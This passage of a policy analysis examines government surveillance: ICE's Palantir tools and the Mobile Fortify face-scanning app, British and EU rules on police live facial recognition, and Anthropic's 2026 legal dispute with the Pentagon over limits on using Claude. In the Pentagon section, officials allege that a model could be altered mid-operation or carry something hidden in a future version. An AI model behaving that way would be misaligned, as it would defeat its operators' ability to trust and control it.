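Mobile Fortify helps officers identify someone in front of them, while software from Palantir helps them decide where to go. In April 2025 Palantir won a $30 million contract to build a platform called ImmigrationOS for ICE.

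Another Palantir tool, called ELITE, uses generative AI to extract addresses from records such as warrants. Citing a leaked user guide, Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, reports that ELITE maps potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each and a score for how likely the address is to be right. Officers can use the map to choose neighbourhoods for raids. Some of the data comes from the federal health department. Palantir also supplies ICE with software that uses commercial language models to sort tips, including those from the public.

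Information gathered for one purpose can be used for another. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on individuals can feed into CBP's border screening.

DHS's yearly inventory of its AI systems, released in January 2026, shows how it rates their risks. Under the Trump administration's rules, a system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. ICE must then assess its effects, monitor it and offer a way to appeal. DHS rated ELITE as not high-impact because it only supplies addresses. Hendrix objects that those addresses help decide which neighbourhoods ICE raids.

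Mobile Fortify was rated high-impact, but FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found that ICE had been using it for months without the safeguards required for that rating. ICE had not finished an impact assessment and had no appeal process for people who wanted to contest a result. The rules required agencies to stop using any high-impact system that still lacked those safeguards in April 2026.

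### Extending the scans to local police

Local police can enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements with ICE. 404 Media reported in November 2025 that CBP had launched Mobile Identify, an app for these officers. After a face scan, the app displays instructions either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) described a larger plan, laid out in an internal DHS document, for an app that would let officers at potentially more than a thousand local agencies search hundreds of millions of images to check someone's immigration status. The document dates the app's launch to September 2025, so some officers may already have had it. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Cox that the plan would have local police making immigration decisions they have no training to make.

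In places that join, a traffic stop or a call for help could become an immigration check. It is also unclear how anyone would challenge a wrong match.

### The 2023 directive

In September 2023, six months after Biden's second Summit for Democracy, DHS issued Directive 026-11 on face recognition. The directive required tests for bias and gave the department's privacy and civil rights offices a role in oversight. It barred officials from using a face match as the sole basis for civil enforcement, which includes most immigration arrests. It also stated that DHS does not use face recognition for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

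American officials used similar words to condemn surveillance in Xinjiang. But when Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the policy, he cited risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, according to Perkins Coie's *DHS Announces New Artificial Intelligence and Facial Recognition*. A companion policy on AI also relied on an executive order from President Trump's first term. The evidence linking the directive to values framing is therefore mainly who issued it and when.

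The directive had some effect. As it required, DHS published a report in January 2025 reviewing the performance of eight uses of the technology, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*. But the same administration bought face searches from Clearview AI, a company that collects photographs from social media without consent. Paromita Shah, a lawyer who campaigns for immigrants' rights, reviewed DHS's 2024 AI inventory and found that the department kept approving systems despite finding that they could produce bias or error.

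### How the limits disappeared

The directive was still on the DHS website on 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, and disappeared soon afterwards. Illinois and Chicago say DHS had rescinded it by 14 February. ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify in May. In September, during a large immigration operation in Chicago, ICE signed a new Clearview contract worth up to $9.2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*.

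The binding view predicts this order of events. A government that talked about democratic values limited its use of face recognition, and its successor stopped using that language and removed the limits within weeks.

But as with ICE's spyware contract, the drive for more deportations, which Congress funded generously in July 2025, would explain the change just as well. The order of events is also uncertain. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the DHS privacy analysis to 1 February 2025, when the directive was still in place. If that is right, officials were preparing the app before they dropped the rules, and work on it may have begun under Biden. However, the technology magazine WIRED reported that DHS approved the app only after removing its department-wide limits.

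It is also uncertain how much the directive would have prevented. It let only citizens opt out, and only from uses outside law enforcement, so Gutierrez could not have used it to refuse a scan. Officers could have complied with the ban on relying solely on a match by asking a few more questions. The requirement for review before deployment might have mattered more, since ICE began using the app before finishing its impact assessment.

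Some safeguards survived the change of government. Congress had made the AI inventory a legal requirement in 2022, and DHS kept publishing it, which is how the public learned that Mobile Fortify lacked an appeal process. The White House also kept a revised version of its rules for high-impact AI. The directive was easier to remove because it was a department policy, which a new secretary could withdraw without asking Congress.

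### How the government defends the tool

DHS told *The Washington Post* that Mobile Fortify operates under "formal privacy oversight", with "strict limits" on access, use and retention. When 404 Media asked about face scans in the street, the department would not confirm or deny its methods. The advocacy groups report that DHS has not released a policy for the app, despite requests from Congress.

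Its broader justification is the duty to enforce immigration law. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported that Tricia McLaughlin, then a DHS spokesperson, called the Illinois lawsuit "baseless" and said that enforcing federal law is a clear federal responsibility. The practical reason, according to an email to ICE staff, was to identify people whose identity officers did not know.

None of these arguments depends on China or on a race for AI. Officials removed the safeguards without invoking the struggle against autocracy, which is evidence, at least in this case, against the view that values framing loosens limits. Critics also have fewer official promises to cite, since an administration that promises only to enforce immigration law can answer them with the number of deportations.

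### Courts, Congress and the states

Critics associate the tools with autocracy. Hendrix titles a section of his account of DHS "Automating authoritarianism", and the advocacy groups subtitled their report "Oligarchs, Immigration Enforcement and the Threat to Democracy". There is little sign that such comparisons, with China or with autocracies in general, have changed any decision by a court, Congress or a state.

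In September 2025 nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, but the agency kept using it. The senators argued that the technology was often inaccurate, especially for people of colour, and threatened privacy and free speech.

Congress came closer to restricting a related practice, the purchase of personal data. In September 2025 ICE subscribed to Penlink, a service that can identify the phones in a chosen area and follow their movements over time. ICE's lawyers reason that the agency needs no warrant because it buys the data from a vendor instead of demanding it from a phone company. In 2024 members of both parties in the House of Representatives voted to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a warrant. Supporters appealed to the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, but the Senate never took up the bill.

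The states have also relied on law. Illinois and Chicago argued that DHS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and violated the state's privacy protections, including a 2008 law on face scans that long predates talk of an AI race. Minnesota brought a similar case against the administration. The ACLU also sued over stops and arrests there, citing the use of facial recognition. In Maine, people who filmed ICE arrests allege that DHS used Mobile Fortify and other tools to intimidate them.

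The Illinois case got furthest in challenging Mobile Fortify, but Judge Sara Ellis dismissed it on 30 November 2026, before any judge had ruled on the app. She found that the state and city had not shown standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that she did not condone the government's conduct. But many of the officers had left Illinois before the lawsuit began, and the return the plaintiffs feared had not happened on the same scale.

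The Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged face scans alongside roving patrols, warrantless arrests and riot control weapons. Ellis gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to refile and urged them to focus on policies that affect them directly and that officers still enforce. A narrower case about the app might meet that standard, since DHS will keep the photographs for years, but Illinois would probably have to show that officers still scan people there.

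## Police facial recognition in Britain and the European Union

British police scan millions of faces in the street each year, a practice that EU law forbids in most circumstances. Britain and the EU describe other countries' surveillance in similar terms. In March 2021 they imposed sanctions on the same Chinese officials on the same day over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Britain and every EU member have also signed the European Convention on Human Rights. But the EU has passed a law on police facial recognition and Britain has not, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of law from the effect of language.

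Britain and the European Union rely less on values framing than the Biden administration did, but both condemn Chinese repression in the name of human rights, so they are still open to a charge of hypocrisy.

### How British use grew

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 but rarely used it until 2024. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counts 23 deployments in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology, but her figures match the national trend. Police scanned about 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, according to the British parliament's science and technology office, POST. In *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, Wilding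 and Boffey found from police records that this was more than twice as many as in 2023.

In January 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, promised to pay for 40 more camera vans, according to Biometric Update's *UK announces largest ever facial recognition rollout as part of policing reforms*. With the ten it had already funded, each of the 43 forces in England and Wales would have at least one. Thirteen forces were using live facial recognition by March. The Met scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of the year, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026), a report by a civil liberties group. At that pace it would scan about 5 million in 2026, more than all forces combined scanned in 2024 (own calculation).

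The Met is also moving from vans to fixed cameras. In a trial in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, it used cameras mounted on lampposts in 24 operations. It reported 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* (2026). It then said it would install similar cameras across the West End by the end of 2026 and more elsewhere from 2027, with no limit on the number of sites. Oxford Street was due to get cameras in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

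In May 2026 the Met used live facial recognition for the first time as part of policing a protest, a far-right march called Unite the Kingdom. Big Brother Watch (2026), a campaign group that criticised the Met's trial of handheld scanners, reported that 100 officers were testing them by November. The scanners work much like Mobile Fortify, the American immigration app. British police are also searching stored photographs more often, with 252,798 searches through the Police National Database in 2024, up from 138,720 the year before.

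Results vary widely from place to place. Police on London's railways spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). Essex police made 117 arrests from 2.2 million scans in 2024 and 2025, a far lower rate than in Croydon. The Home Office credits the Croydon cameras with strong results and cites a 10.5 per cent fall in local crime, but gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras.

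### What the accuracy figures measure

When the similarity between a passing face and one on the watchlist reaches a set threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. It immediately deletes everyone else's data.

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Met's system produced 2,077 alerts. Of these, 2,067 identified the right person, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The Met reported a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent. That figure divides the ten false alerts by everyone the cameras scanned, so it also shows roughly how many people that was:

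10 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 3.3 million faces (own calculation)

Because the Met rounded the rate, the number of faces scanned could be anywhere from about 2.9 million to 4 million. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* puts it at more than three million. As a share of alerts, the error rate was about 0.5 per cent, roughly 1,600 times as high as the rate per face scanned. Both rates are correct. The rate per face scanned is the risk to a passer-by, and the rate per alert is the chance that an officer who gets an alert is looking at the wrong person.

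Fewer than half of correct alerts led to an arrest. One reason is that watchlists include people under court orders, such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop simply to check that they are complying. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Garbett counts 925 people whom the Met stopped in 2025 without further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The accuracy figures also leave out wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert.

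Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 40 per cent, chance alone would produce eight or more such errors out of ten about once in 80 times, and if it was half, about once in 18 (own calculation). The Met's statement is hard to accept unless about half the people it scanned were Black, or it used a different test. Even a real imbalance would not prove that the software is biased, because a watchlist with many Black faces gives Black passers-by more chances of a false match.

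### What the High Court decided

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policy had no clear criteria for whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras. Police forces could remedy this by writing clearer rules themselves, without waiting for Parliament.

The next major case arose from a false match in February 2024, when cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned him anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. That May he and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. According to the judgment, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the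 Met asked for a pause to review the policy, published a new one in September and paid Thompson a settlement. But the Met had decided on a review two months before the claim, so the lawsuit may not have caused the change.

Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy, which allows live facial recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. They argued that this still let officers use it almost anywhere busy. The High Court rejected that argument on 21 April 2026. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the rules on locations, watchlists and approval by senior officers limited the police enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

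Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the ruling left significant questions unanswered because the claimants framed their case narrowly. They accepted that the police have the power to use the technology, and did not argue that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges therefore did not reach the part of the Convention's test that mentions democracy, which requires any government interference with private life to be "necessary in a democratic society".

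The court also refused to admit a mathematical analysis of how much of London the policy covers, saying it did not help decide whether the policy was lawful. The policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or its growth, is in the top quarter for the local police area, so a large part of the city could qualify. The court did not decide whether fixed cameras would make it impossible to move around London without being scanned, because the case concerned the existing policy. Big Brother Watch plans to appeal and, in *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, calls for police to use the cameras only in the most serious cases.

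### The law Britain plans

The government held a consultation on a new law from December 2025 to February 2026, and published its response on 4 November. It promised a legally binding code of practice, independent tests for bias, and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using facial recognition. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police could use the technology only in areas where they believe wanted people could be present. This would rarely stop a deployment in central London, where a wanted person could be on almost any busy street.

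The law also aims to help the police adopt new surveillance tools that make policing more effective, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. A week later, MPs on the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that they would investigate police technology.

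Ministers say the safeguards are meant to give the public confidence in the cameras, and the announcement mentions neither China nor autocracy. In the Home Office's survey, 64 per cent of people supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it, so ministers face little pressure from voters to restrict it. Garbett calls freedom from surveillance without suspicion a democratic principle, but the government had already decided to buy the vans.

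### What the EU bans

The EU starts from the opposite position. Since 2 February 2025 Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which includes live facial recognition. The ban has three exceptions, and each covers only what is strictly necessary:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
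- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, where the national maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They need permission from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and report each use to regulators. Police can use the system only if their country has passed its own law allowing it, and countries may choose stricter rules or keep the ban complete.

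Most of the Met's live facial recognition would be illegal under these rules. A high crime rate would not justify scanning, and a superintendent's approval would not be enough to authorise it. Officers could not scan a crowd for people wanted for shoplifting or to check on sex offenders. Police in the German city of Frankfurt began live scanning near the main station in 2025 under a state law that uses the exceptions, but they need a court order for each person they search for.

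The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This could be a large gap, because governments make the initial decision about what counts as national security. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that case concerned telephone and internet data, and nobody has yet tested how far the ruling limits the Act's exclusion.

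The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. In October 2026 French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, according to Crow's Nest. The Act forbids untargeted searches and requires police to get approval within 48 hours when they search for a particular suspect, unless they are first identifying a suspect from evidence linked to the crime. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most high-risk rules until December 2027 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The package kept the ban on live scanning and added one on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

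### How the ban took shape

When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager said there was no room for mass surveillance in European society. The proposal already contained exceptions. Its list of crimes covered 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and was longer than the final list.

The European Parliament wanted stricter rules. In October 2021 it passed a non-binding resolution calling for a ban on automated recognition in public places, and in June 2023 it voted by 499 to 28 for a version of the Act that banned live scanning, with no exception for the police. That version would also have banned most searches of recorded footage unless a judge approved them for a serious crime.

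National governments wanted their police to have more freedom to use the technology. Their version, agreed in December 2022, had broader exceptions and excluded national security, an exclusion France strongly defended. They reached a deal with Parliament in December 2023 after three days of negotiations. Governments won back live scanning for the three purposes, the national security exclusion and much freer use of recorded footage. Parliament got a shorter list of crimes, a higher sentence threshold and extra duties to assess and register the systems.

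Values arguments probably affected the result, since the ban remained the rule and governments had to justify each exception. Some members of the European Parliament explicitly compared the technology with China's. After the deal, Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, complained that the EU seemed to want to compete with China in high-tech repression as well as in technology. But other arguments also supported a ban. The EU's data protection regulators had called for a general ban in June 2021 because of privacy and discrimination, and European privacy law was older than the AI race. The drafting is modest evidence for the binding view, because language about rights helped produce a statute that limits the police, but the governments that professed those values did the most to weaken it.

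### Hungary's ban on Pride

Hungary tested the new ban within weeks. On 18 March 2025 its parliament banned public gatherings that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, which in practice meant Budapest Pride. The law let police use facial recognition to identify attendees, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). A related change allowed facial recognition for petty offences in general.

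Attending a banned march is not among the AI Act's 16 kinds of serious crime, so scanning the crowd live to find people to fine would be illegal. Hungary's police send images to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. Whether this breaks the ban depends on how long the process takes. The Act counts a system as real-time if it identifies people without significant delay, and short delays still count, so that police cannot use them to get around the rules. Civil liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system could work quickly enough to fall under the ban. If police searched the images days later, only the weaker rules on recorded footage would apply, and those had not yet taken effect.

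Enforcement was weak as well. Countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the Act and to set penalties. The Act also lets each country decide whether to fine its own public bodies, so Hungary would largely have been responsible for punishing its own authorities. The Commission can take a member state to court, but on the day of the march, more than three months after Hungary's law passed, it was still studying the law and had not opened a case over facial recognition.

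Appeals to values did no better. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, publicly called on Hungary to let the march go ahead, and Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, told her to stay out of it. Thomas Risse had used Orbán as an example of a leader nobody could entrap, and Orbán's response fit that description.

Police banned the march, but Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a city event, and on 28 June well over 100,000 people took part. In July police said they would not take action against the marchers. Prosecutors charged Karácsony the following January. The size of the crowd seems to have protected the marchers more than the AI Act or von der Leyen's appeal. But at the time the Act's ban had taken effect and its penalties had not, so a similar law today would face more serious enforcement.

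### Britain, the EU and the United States compared

| | Language | Law on police facial recognition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Human rights abroad; growth and security for AI | No specific statute; general human rights and data law; bill promised | Live scanning of millions of faces a year, and growing |
| EU | Fundamental rights and democracy; no named rival in the AI Act | Ban on live scanning with three exceptions; weaker rules for recorded footage | Few live deployments; searches of recorded footage |
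| United States | Democracy against autocracy until January 2025, then dominance | No specific federal statute; some state and city laws | Street scans by immigration officers; little live scanning |

Police use of live facial recognition corresponds more closely to statute than to official statements. Britain and the EU say similar things about rights, but Britain, which has no statute on live facial recognition, uses it far more. The American record points the same way, since a written limit that did not come from Congress disappeared within weeks of a change of government. Repealing the EU's ban would take the agreement of the Parliament and a large majority of member states.

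But the EU's statute may be a result of restraint as well as a cause of it. Few police forces in the EU used live facial recognition before the ban, so it had little to stop. Britain was still in the EU when its police began their trials, and it was subject to the same data protection rules as other members, so something else must have made its police readier to use the technology. Britain's long experience of street cameras and its high public support may explain part of the difference, and the same attitudes could explain why Parliament never passed a ban.

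The United States has no federal statute on police facial recognition either, yet American police make little use of live scanning. In 2019 San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, and other cities followed. Such local laws may explain some of the restraint, but they have not always prevented live scanning. In 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private camera network despite a city ordinance restricting facial recognition.

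The EU's law fits the pattern that Dudziak's history of desegregation suggested. It strictly bans live scanning, which people notice, but sets looser rules, which take effect later, for searches of recorded footage, which people mostly do not notice. Britain does not fit the pattern, because its police have expanded their use of both.

The wording of a statute matters as much as its existence. After the 2020 ruling, the Met wrote clearer rules, the High Court approved them, and deployments rose from six in 2022 to 231 in 2025. Britain's planned law could likewise increase deployments by giving the police firmer legal ground. If scanning keeps growing after the bill passes, counting countries with statutes would wrongly suggest that Britain had become more restrained.

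## The dispute over military and surveillance uses of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the best-known advocates of democratic values framing, and he explained the refusal partly in those terms. Anthropic expected the government's response to cost it billions of dollars, so this is probably the best available test of whether the framing can lead a company to give up something valuable.

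### The two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin described what followed, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon had looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

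These limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow the limits. They did not seem to worry officials at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance.

In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a new military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

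The clause matters because American law permits a good deal of surveillance. If Pentagon lawyers agreed with ICE lawyers that the government can buy phone location data without a warrant, an "all lawful uses" contract would let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze such data on millions of Americans.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and an essential supplier. Amodei publicly rejected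 the clause on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

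Accounts date the designation differently because Hegseth announced it on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. The legal date is therefore 3 March, the date the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But agencies had begun cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post.

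Hegseth had used two laws. One, which Congress first passed in 2010, covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which an excluded company appeals directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic therefore filed both a lawsuit in San Francisco and a petition in Washington on 9 March.

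### What each side argued

Hegseth said that the military must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". He accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and said that the president and the American people would decide the military's future, "not unelected tech executives". This is also an argument from democracy, because voters can remove a president who misuses AI but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

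The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. Such calls would be impractical during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the government's case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

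Anthropic gave reliability and individual rights as reasons for its proposed limits. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from knowing how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. The company thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for domestic surveillance might gather more information about Americans than the user intended. On rights, Anthropic argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In his public statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

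Only the argument about rights depends on values framing. The argument about reliability rests on an engineering judgment that any cautious company might make, and it should matter less as models improve, whereas better models increase the danger to rights. In his January essay, Amodei likewise takes a harder line on domestic surveillance than on autonomous weapons.

The surveillance limit in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon also protected only Americans. If mass surveillance is wrong because of what it does to the people being watched, it is not obvious why citizens of allied democracies should have less protection.

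### What the court in San Francisco decided

Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the lawsuit continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She decided whether the government could punish Anthropic as it had, but not whether the two uses were acceptable or whether a company should be able to restrict the military. She described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

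To win its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Lin found direct evidence of this last point in a four-page memo by Michael, the government's only written justification for the designation. The memo was dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

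The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the measures came only after the company refused the new clause. Lin was not persuaded, because the limits had been in place throughout two years of praise and security clearances, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

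Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the older law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. The government dropped that claim once Anthropic explained that it has no access to models it has delivered, and argued instead that the company might hide something in a future version. At a hearing in July its lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them like hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. But the government conceded that this was true of every company's models, which left a loss of trust as the only reason for singling out Anthropic.

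Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to notice and a chance to respond, but she rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The ruling protects a company's right to argue publicly with the government about its terms, but not the terms themselves. If the Pentagon had let its agreement with Anthropic lapse and bought another model, Anthropic would probably have had no case.

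### The opposite result in Washington

The D.C. Circuit came to the opposite conclusion about the 2018 law, declining on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war.

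At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude if it did not trust the model, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such less intrusive measures first.

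On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the disagreement was not purely partisan.

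On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the full court would probably take it up, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

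Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 in much the same position that MeriTalk described in April. It could not win Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they could use it for other work and other agencies could still buy it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

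The break between the government and Anthropic was never complete. In April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### What competitors accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, which supported his claim. Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause, so companies that have signed since January have presumably accepted it.

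OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its agreement with the Pentagon reflected the company's principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force, and that the Pentagon already followed these in law and policy. By that account the two companies wanted similar limits, but OpenAI was willing to rely on the government's existing rules, while Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the rules changed. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer.

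Some employees of the competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but OpenAI still supplied the Pentagon.

### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The survey came before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the answers do not reflect the partisan argument that followed.

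The survey covered six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. In each set, AI either advised people, acted with a human involved in the decision, or acted by itself. Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as people had less control over the decision. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries.

Anthropic refused to allow this use, and people in China ranked it last, as people in the democracies did. Values framing would predict a clearer difference, although people in China may answer questions on military policy more cautiously. The ranking also doesn't show how many people would oppose such weapons if their own army wanted them.

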